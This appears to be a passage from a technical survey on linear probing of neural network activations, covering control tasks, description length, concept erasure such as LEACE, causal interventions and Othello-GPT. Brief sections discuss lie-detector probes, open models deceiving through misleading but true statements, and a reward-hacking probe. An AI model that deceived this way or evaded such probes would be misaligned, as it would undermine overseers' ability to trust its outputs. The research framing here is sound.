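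The two sides are answering different questions. One is whether the information is present, which the theorem settles without an experiment. Most researchers who use linear probes instead want to know whether the model has put the information into a convenient form, and for that purpose the limits on the probe are part of the measurement. On baselines, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls.

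### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.99 costs 0.014 bits, one with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. But Bob needs the probe too, so the full cost is

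description length = bits for the probe + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

A probe that memorises thousands of words may predict the labels well, but it takes many bits to describe.

Alice can also avoid sending the probe. She sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels uncompressed, and both train the same probe on those. She uses that probe to compress the next block of labels, then both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. In this "online" version, the total message is short if the probe learns from few examples. It needs only an ordinary probe trained several times, and its results agreed well with those of the version that counts the probe's own bits.

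Voita and Titov applied both versions to the part-of-speech task and its control, using a network with two hidden layers. The description lengths below are in kilobits and include the bits for the probe.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Length, real | Length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

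At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differed by less than 6 points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. With about 950,000 training words, that was roughly 0.09 bits per real tag and 0.5 bits per random tag, compared with 5.5 bits per tag without a probe. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity would be negative, but the real tags still took fewer bits. The bit counts were also more stable than accuracy when the researchers changed the size of the probe.

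The real part-of-speech tags have a shorter description at ELMo's layer 1, but the gap between real and random tags is larger at layer 2, where selectivity was also higher. These results therefore don't settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

### How far a limit on k helps

A sparse probe has a short description, which limits how much it can memorise, and this limit can be estimated. Naming five neurons out of 16,384 takes about 63 bits, and the five weights and the constant take another 96 at 16 bits each, for a total of 159. If the control task assigns random yes-or-no labels to 5,000 equally common words, even the best of the roughly 2¹⁵⁹ possible probes will almost certainly get no more than about 61 per cent of the labels right. A dense probe on the same layer has 16,385 adjustable numbers, far more than it needs to memorise the labels.

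The protection depends on having plenty of data, because 159 bits is more than enough to fit chance patterns in only 100 labelled texts. With enough data, a small k largely answers the first objection. If a probe with five neurons is accurate on new examples, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to predict the label.

A small k doesn't prevent the second error, because a single neuron can detect the wrong thing perfectly. The feature that identified AI writing by its punctuation came close to doing this. Control tasks don't prevent the error either, because their random labels are unrelated to punctuation. A probe that relies on punctuation will therefore fail the control task and get an excellent selectivity score. Description length could even favour the wrong interpretation, because a superficial cue often gives a simpler rule than the concept does.

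### Properties that the training didn't require

Activations contain many properties that a probe could pick up by mistake, including some that the network had no reason to learn. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the answer. They then probed for tense with sentences in both tenses, using different verbs to train and test the probe.

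In one of the network designs, the tense probe was 82.8 per cent accurate after training on past-tense sentences and 82.9 per cent after training on the same amount of mixed data. Results were similar for whether the subject was singular or plural (78.8 against 79.5 per cent) and whether the object was (75.5 against 76.1). Guessing would give 50 per cent. The automatic labels didn't separate the tenses perfectly, since they agreed with an existing benchmark on only 89 per cent of sentences, but a few mislabelled sentences are unlikely to explain why the difference is so small.

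Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent in the same design, which was still above chance. In separate artificial tasks, the networks encoded properties that occurred in the training data only as random noise.

The probes in this experiment may well have detected tense itself, but that doesn't show that the networks learned tense in order to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It's even harder to tell which task a property serves in large language models, because they learn from huge amounts of varied text. Their activations probably encode a text's topic, style and layout as well as its meaning.

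### Truth and its companions

Truth is a difficult case for probes because true statements also tend to be familiar, widely repeated and unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that their falsehood probe detected unexpected endings.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two methods for finding out what a model believes. Azaria and Mitchell train a classifier on statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues use no labels and look for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. Both methods failed to generalise "in very basic ways" in experiments on LLaMA 30b (summarised in *still no lie detector for llms*). Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

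A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect what most people believe. If most people believe a statement, they generally reject its negation, so common belief, like truth, gives opposite answers for the two. Labels help distinguish truth from common belief only on statements where they differ, so a training set of facts about capital cities won't separate them, but one that includes popular misconceptions might.

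Even a perfect truth probe wouldn't necessarily detect deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, if a seller says "this car has had one owner" and leaves out that the owner crashed it twice, a probe for false statements wouldn't flag the statement because it is true.

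### Reasoning or question format?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that even perfect accuracy can be very weak evidence that a model represents a concept. They used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which test deduction (LogiQA), induction (ARC-Challenge) and abduction, or choosing the best explanation (αNLI). A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy.

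But every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. The αNLI questions also had two possible answers, while the others had four. A probe that identified which dataset each question came from would score 100 per cent without detecting anything about reasoning.

To test this, Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict the activations from the source, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. Its accuracy was about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. They conclude that format accounts for all of the original result.

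The conclusion goes too far, because source and reasoning type are the same label in this dataset and regressing out one also removes the other. Subtracting each source's average activation leaves three groups with the same average, and a logistic regression can then do no better than setting its weights to zero. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented deduction, induction and abduction perfectly. Another check is also hard to interpret. A classifier that used only the number of options scored 33.3 per cent, but the two-option questions are all abductive, so a sensible rule based on that number would get two-thirds right.

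The experiment shows that the first probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model has separate types of reasoning, but it doesn't rule them out. Testing for them would require data whose source doesn't reveal the type of reasoning. For example, researchers could train the probe on LogiQA and αNLI, then test it on other benchmarks for deduction and abduction, such as FOLIO and AbductionRules.

### The final answer or the next word?

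Some researchers train probes to predict a model's final answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. If the probe succeeds, the model may have already decided, but Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) offer another explanation in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name, whether or not it eventually chooses that candidate.

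To separate the two, they used artificial puzzles with several named candidates and kept only those the model eventually solved. In each puzzle, they picked the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, provided it hadn't yet named the right one. At that token they trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

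| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probe could read the final answer from Qwen3.5-4B just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose from 18 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer to 39 per cent four tokens before and 86 per cent one token before. A researcher who tested only the last of these positions might think the probe had detected a decision.

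A probe can fail even when the information is present, so Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to Qwen's activations. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7 per cent. The probe would therefore probably have detected a natural signal of that strength in the same direction, but it could have missed a weaker one or one in a different form.

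The pattern reversed with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the next-mention probe beat its own by 23. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent of the time, so it was following the model rather than the facts. However, the model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, and an attempt to test these differences one at a time failed because some probes didn't train properly.

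Han and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards a different candidate. To check the method, they applied the intervention at the point where the model was about to give its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. They call the test "uninterpretable" and rightly draw no conclusion from it, because an intervention that has no effect even there may be the wrong kind.

In a further exploratory test, the researchers replaced the whole activation vector before one candidate's name with the vector from before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer hardly ever changed. The full vector has to contain whatever produces the next word, so the change of name is little evidence of what the probe had found.

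### Checks for each error

Random labels can test whether a probe is memorising, provided they are assigned to the units the probe could memorise. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, track selectivity while a model trains. When a property belongs to a pair or triple of tokens, they assign the random labels to pairs or triples instead of single words. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which uses artificial tasks with a known structure, control probes for one yes-or-no property stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent while the real probes exceeded 99.9 per cent, a gap too large for memorising to explain.

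Shuffled labels can also test whether a probe is detecting only a specific correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will let it recover an answer when researchers insert them elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they were detecting more than position.

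Testing a probe on a different kind of data is more useful for detecting correlates that nobody has thought of, since a shortcut in one dataset may not exist in another. The deception probes that ranked honest answers above lies failed this kind of test. Passing is informative only if the new data breaks the old correlation. If deductive questions have longer passages in every benchmark, a deduction probe that only measures length will still pass.

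When researchers know the likely correlate, they can match the negative and positive examples on it. The strictest version is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the concept. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, made such pairs from ordinary Spanish sentences. Their program changes "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer, masculine) to "la programadora talentosa" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It also turns "the woman gave birth to 6 babies" into "the man gave birth to 6 babies". The new sentence is implausible, but with both versions in the data, the mention of birth no longer indicates the gender.

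Probes on whole-sentence activations predicted gender with over 90 per cent accuracy on the original sentences. Accuracy fell to around 60 per cent after the researchers added altered sentences, so the probes had probably relied mostly on the surrounding words.

Not every concept allows such pairs. The Spanish noun "puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so its gender can't be changed without changing the noun. Amini and colleagues therefore used only nouns for people and animals. For a noun like "puente", a probe that has memorised the word and one that detects its gender will always give the same answer.

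## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that detects exactly the right concept can put large weights on measurements that the model ignores. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why this happens with similar linear classifiers trained on brain recordings. They warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

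### A perfect probe with a misleading weight

Their simplest example has two measurements. One picks up the signal of interest along with a strong disturbance, such as the patient's heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance. The same thing could happen with two neurons:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Here s is +1 if the text is French and −1 if it isn't, and n is Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The probe x₁ − x₂ equals s, so it is always right. A probe on x₁ alone is right about 69 per cent of the time, and one on x₂ alone does no better than guessing. The perfect probe gives both neurons weights of the same size, even though x₂ by itself carries no information about whether the text is French.

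Suppose the rest of the model reads only x₁ and treats the text as French whenever x₁ is positive.

| Neuron set to zero | Probe's accuracy | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | none |
| x₂ | 69% | none |
| x₁ | 50% | can no longer respond to French |

Removing x₂ ruins the probe's accuracy but does not affect the model. The probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to the model's performance, because the model never subtracts the noise and so recognises French only 69 per cent of the time.

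### Where the weights come from

The misleading weight is a normal result of fitting a linear classifier. Let y be +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, with equal numbers of each, and shift the measurements so that their averages are zero. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average of (w·x − y)². Setting the slope of this average to zero gives

Σw = average of yx = ½d, so w = ½Σ⁻¹d

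where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements and d is the difference between the two class means. In the example, d is (2, 0), because x₂ has the same mean in both classes. The rows of Σ are (5, 4) and (4, 4), and the rows of its inverse are (1, −1) and (−1, 1.25). The formula therefore gives w = (1, −1), the perfect probe.

The weights match the mean differences only when the measurements are uncorrelated and equally variable. Otherwise, the weights also depend on which noise the probe can cancel. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the useless measurement gets twice the weight of the useful one.

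Haufe and colleagues propose correcting the weights by multiplying them by Σ. The result, which they call a pattern, is proportional to the covariance between each measurement and the probe's output. In the example, Σw = (1, 0), so the pattern correctly gives x₂ a value of zero. In simulations with 64 measurements, the patterns had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true distribution of the signal, compared with 0.44 for the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression.

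An L1 penalty raised the figure for the weights to 0.65, so making a probe sparse doesn't solve the problem. A probe on x₁ and x₂ has only two weights, and one of them is still misleading. Sparse probes that select neurons by mean difference would avoid this mistake, but they could still select a neuron that responds to French and has no effect later in the model. A pattern has the same limitation, because it shows where a concept appears and not what the model does with it.

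The difference between d and w also matters when researchers change activations. To turn the probe's output from +1 to −1, they could subtract either (2, 0), along the mean difference, or (1, −1), along the weights. The first lowers x₁ by 2 and the second by only 1, so the second has half the effect on a model that reads only x₁. Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported a similar contrast for true and false statements. Probes based on mean differences generalised about as well as other probes, but their directions had more influence on the model's output.

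### Removing a concept from BERT

A more direct test is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed every direction that a linear probe could use, however many neurons it involved, whereas the single-neuron ablations in Pythia could miss information that other neurons duplicate.

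Their method, iterative null-space projection, starts with a trained linear probe whose weight matrix W has one row per class. It then removes the part of each activation that the probe responds to:

h′ = (I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W)h

After this, Wh′ = 0, so the probe gives the same output for every input. (If some rows of W are redundant, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) A new probe may still predict the concept from what remains, so the researchers repeat the training and projection until a new probe does hardly better than always choosing the most common class.

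The two-neuron example shows why one round may not be enough. Projecting out (1, −1) turns both neurons into s/2 + n, and a new probe can still recognise French 60 per cent of the time. A second round removes the new probe's direction too, leaving (0, 0). This erases the concept, but it also erases the noise n, which the model might have used for something else.

Elazar and colleagues therefore included a control that removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT's last layer, where the activation vector has 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent.

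| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
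| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The clearest evidence of use is for parts of speech. Removing the 12 tags did far more damage than removing 264 random directions. BERT then made the kind of mistakes one would expect, replacing "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after.

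The probes identified phrase boundaries much better than guessing would, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. The last layer may hold this information without needing it, perhaps because earlier layers have already used it.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the activation, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, accuracy fell from 57 to 4.7 per cent after either kind of removal. By their own rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations at this layer.

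Another control tested whether the method had removed more than the intended property. The researchers gave the correct labels back to BERT as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 97 per cent with the 12 part-of-speech tags but only 74 per cent with grammatical relations, so for grammatical relations the projection had also removed other useful information. These scores may understate the damage, since the retraining and the correct labels could help even an undamaged model.

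Across the six properties, the probes' accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (absolute value about 0.09, p = 0.871). With six properties, a rank correlation has to be about 0.89 to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The result is therefore weak evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses, though it is often cited for that claim. The number of directions removed also varied from 22 to 738, mostly because the properties have different numbers of classes. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing than the correlation.

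The layers where a probe reads a property most accurately can also differ from the layers where the model depends on it most. When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, probes could read part-of-speech information well in every layer, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11.

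If removing a concept leaves a model's output unchanged, the model may still use that concept, because later layers can sometimes reconstruct it. Elazar and colleagues left the word visible to BERT, removed part-of-speech information from each of the first seven layers in turn, and trained new probes on the layers after it. Those probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The projection removes only what a linear probe can detect, and BERT's nonlinear later layers can use what is left.

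### Removing as little as possible

Null-space projection can remove hundreds of directions because it subtracts along the probe's weights, which depend on noise as well as on the concept. Belrose and colleagues developed a more economical method in *LEACE* (2023). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives its formula as

h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. The formula rescales the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, uses the projection P to pick out the part that varies with the concept, and reverses the rescaling before subtracting that part. For a concept with two values, this simplifies to

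h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d

LEACE uses the probe's weights to measure how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference. In the two-neuron example, it subtracts s from x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, which gives (n, n). This removes the information about French in one step and keeps the noise, whereas null-space projection needed two steps and removed both.

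LEACE removes all covariance between the activations and the concept, so no linear probe trained on them can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. It also makes the smallest average squared change to the activations of any method that achieves this with a fixed linear transformation and shift. It needs labels to calculate the transformation, but not to apply it to new inputs. A variant that uses the label of each input subtracts what a regression on the labels predicts, much as Sahoo and colleagues did with question formats.

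The guarantee has limits even for linear probes. Suppose a score is always 0 for English texts, but for French texts it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both languages have a mean score of 0, yet a French text scores higher than an English one only a third of the time, so the AUC is 0.33, or 0.67 with the sign reversed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point about AUC in general terms. A nonlinear probe or the later layers of a model could separate these two languages perfectly.

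When the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, w and d point the same way, so it doesn't matter which one is used. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that under these conditions, erasing a concept with a steering direction is the same operation as LEACE. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so two research groups that say they "remove the same concept" may be making quite different changes.

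### When the concept has company

All these methods use labels to find the concept, so they can also remove other properties that correlate with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show formally that even in the most favourable case, where the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, a trained probe will still tend to give weight to other features.

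A penalty on squared weights can lead a probe to use a coordinate it doesn't need. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for French texts and −1 for others, a second is +1 for texts about politics and −1 for others, and the two agree on 90 per cent of the training texts. The first coordinate alone identifies French texts perfectly, but the penalty makes the total loss lower when both coordinates get some weight. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared weights, least squares gives a weight of 0.81 to French and 0.14 to politics.

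If a researcher projects out this direction, the remaining signal mostly tracks whether the text is about politics, and a new probe can use it to recognise French with 90 per cent accuracy. Another round of projection then removes that signal too. If the model gets worse at predicting words, the researcher might conclude that it was using the language of the text when it was using the topic.

A better algorithm can reduce this damage but can't eliminate it. LEACE would leave the second coordinate with only the part of politics that French doesn't linearly predict. If it left politics unchanged, a linear probe could still recognise French from the topic. When two properties are correlated in the data, complete linear removal of one always changes the other. The remedy, as when training a probe, is to use data in which the two properties are independent, which requires knowing which other properties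 matter.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target concept, and intervention selectivity is how little it changes everything else. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels, is a different quantity.)

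They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The other was the number of the noun just before the blank, "keys", which shouldn't affect the verb. After each intervention, separate "validation" probes estimated both properties from the changed activation. The researchers trained these probes on different sentences, chosen so that the two properties were independent.

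Some interventions try to switch the subject from singular to plural, or the reverse, and others try to erase its number altogether. The scores for one activation are

completeness of a switch = 1 − distance(p, p*)

completeness of an erasure = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × distance(p, uniform)

selectivity = 1 − distance(q after, q before)/m

Here p is the set of probabilities the validation probe gives for the target, p* puts all the probability on the new value, and k is the number of possible values. q is the set of probabilities for the other property, and m is the largest distance they could have moved. The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences.

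If the validation probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9 after a switch to plural, completeness is 0.9. If an erasure leaves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each is 0.3 from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 0.4. If the probabilities for "keys" move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67.

Canby and colleagues average each score over the test sentences and combine the averages C and S with the harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which they call reliability. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low. These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

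| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switches, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switches, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Null-space projection | Erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

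AlterRep uses the same probes as null-space projection, but moves the activation to the other side of each probe's boundary instead of removing its component along the probe's direction. The three nonlinear methods make small changes to the coordinates until a neural-network probe predicts the new value. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a contest between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a projection trained to prevent that.

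The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two erasure methods came last in nearly every layer. The highest scores came from FGSM and PGD at layer 4. AlterRep may do best in the later layers because BERT represents the subject's number in a more linear form near the output, where the final step that picks a word is itself linear.

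The low completeness of the erasure methods depends partly on the definition. If a validation probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every erased activation, its output would reveal nothing about the subject, but completeness would be only 0.2 because the definition requires an even split. Canby and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that the model, like the probe, has had no chance to adapt to erased activations. A constant bias towards "singular" could affect BERT's choice of verb. But under this definition, a score of 0.33 doesn't show that two-thirds of the information survived. They also acknowledge that validation probes may behave oddly on erased activations, which don't correspond to any real sentence because English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural.

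Canby and colleagues argue that the most serious criticisms of such interventions, including those of Kumar, Tan and Sharma, apply mainly to erasure. Their results support this for completeness but not for damage to other properties, because every switching method was less selective than the two erasure methods. They measured selectivity on just one other property and didn't test LEACE.

More reliable interventions generally had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. BERT's accuracy was 98.6 per cent without intervention, and AlterRep reduced it to nearly zero at most settings. This drop is less informative than it looks, because the researchers measured it at the last layer, at the position of the missing verb. The activation there has to contain whatever makes BERT choose "locks" over "lock", so changing it will change the verb whether or not BERT worked out the subject's number earlier.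 Han and colleagues' probes had a similar problem just before a model wrote a candidate's name.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a successful probe affect the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to label factual statements "True" or "False", and to give the wrong label. Their probe was a direction at layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction flipped the model's answer on 18 per cent of statements, so the answers depended on it to some extent.

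They then used an SAE with 16,384 features to break the direction into parts. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ and an activation zᵢ, and they ranked the features in two ways:

probe alignment = |w·dᵢ|

gradient sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂zᵢ|

M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", and the gradient is the rate at which M changes with a feature's activation. Of the 100 features that align most with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which M is most sensitive. Chance would give an overlap of 0.6, so the two lists are related, but most of their features differ.

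The researchers ablated a set of features by subtracting each feature's zᵢdᵢ from the activation. They compared "shared" features, which are near the top of both lists, with "probe-only" features, which are near the top of the probe's list but not the other, and with random features. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13 per cent of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't caused by a general breakdown.

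Tiwari and colleagues conclude that many features with large probe weights are mainly readouts, which affect the probe but not the model. Such features would be real cases of x₂ in the two-neuron example. However, the comparison favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output and excluded the most influential features from the probe-only group. When they chose the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent for shared features against 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones.

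A fair test would also ablate features with high gradients that aren't aligned with the probe. The researchers ablated the 16 features with the highest gradients, but they didn't exclude those that were also aligned with the probe. The table compares sets of 16 features, with results averaged over five random seeds. The last column shows the relative change in the probe's output.

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Change in probe's output |
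|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

High gradients alone don't explain the result for shared features, because the features with the highest gradients flipped fewer answers than the shared features did. But without a gradient-only group, we can't tell how much alignment with the probe adds for features of similar gradient.

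The top row of the table is the most important, and it counts against the paper's main conclusion. As with Mei and Ma's probes, a feature's contribution, here zᵢ(w·dᵢ), depends on its activation as well as its weight. Ranking by alignment alone can therefore favour features that are almost never active and whose ablation would change almost nothing.

For the top row, the researchers trained a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's output from as few features as possible, taking activations into account. Although the mask used no information about the model's answers, its top 16 features flipped nearly as many answers as removing the entire direction, and more than the shared features did. Only three of them were also among the 16 features with the highest alignment. When the ranking reflects what the probe reads, the features that matter most to the probe also matter to the model. Tiwari and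 colleagues accept that the failure is specific to rankings that ignore activation, but their title and talk of readouts suggest a broader failure.

Inactive features can't fully explain the weak effect of alignment, though. Ablating the 16 most aligned features removed 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 per cent for the shared set, so at least some of them were strongly active. Ablating them also changed the probe's output three times as much as ablating the shared set, but flipped half as many answers. Some features may therefore be readouts after all.

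It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In one test on 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The paper takes this consistency as a sign that the features carry the probe's truth signal. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so there were far more "True" answers to flip. Features that push the model towards the word "True", whatever the statement, would produce the same pattern. The model had also been told to lie about every statement, but it answered 40 per cent of them correctly.

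The probe's list of important features can also depend on how the probe was fitted. When Tiwari and colleagues tried logistic regression on the same activations, its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent at every penalty strength, but the 30 most important features changed. Only 4 of the 30 were the same with the strongest penalty as with none. The researchers therefore left this probe out of their main analysis. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had warned of this weakness in ranking features by weight.

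These results come from a single preprint and one layer of one model. The researchers also tried the analysis on a probe for reward hacking in Qwen3-8B, but the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26 per cent of that probe's output. Ablating the features that seemed most important changed about a third of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations, but almost none on the original activations. Most of what the probe detected was in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture, so ranking the SAE's features could not identify it.

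## Does changing what the probe reads change behaviour as predicted?

Removing a concept from a model's activations can show only that the model gets worse, which many other kinds of damage would also cause. A stronger test is to change the concept to a different value and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the sentences that Canby and colleagues used, for example, changing the subject from singular to plural in BERT's activations should switch its choice of verb from "locks" to "lock". General damage is unlikely to produce exactly that change.

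### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

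The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the model's best layer. Its error was about 25 per cent on an untrained copy of the model, so it wasn't simply computing the board from the moves.

To test whether the model used this information, they edited one square at a time:

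1. Give the model a partial game and choose a new state for one square, such as black instead of white.
2. Partway through the model, adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe reports the new board. Each adjustment follows the slope of the probe's loss.
3. Run the next layer and repeat the adjustment, for five layers in all.
4. Compare the model's predictions with the moves that are legal on the edited board.

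Repeating the edit matters because later layers can undo it. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour, but the disc kept its new colour after further edits.

If the edited board has N legal moves, the score is the number of illegal moves among the model's top N predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Without an edit, the model made 2.68 errors on average, because its predictions still fitted the old board. With the edit, it averaged 0.12. Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so any board with errors has at least two. The model therefore predicted exactly the legal moves for at least 94 per cent of the edited boards.

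The edits worked even better on 1,000 boards that can't occur in a legal game, where they reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for those boards. The method chose edits using only the probe's reading of the board, not the legal moves. An edit that merely scrambled the predictions would almost never produce the right set of moves. If 8 of 40 empty squares were legal moves, picking 8 squares at random would find the right set about once in 77 million attempts.

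### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed on Othello-GPT because their labels marked discs as black or white. The model instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|
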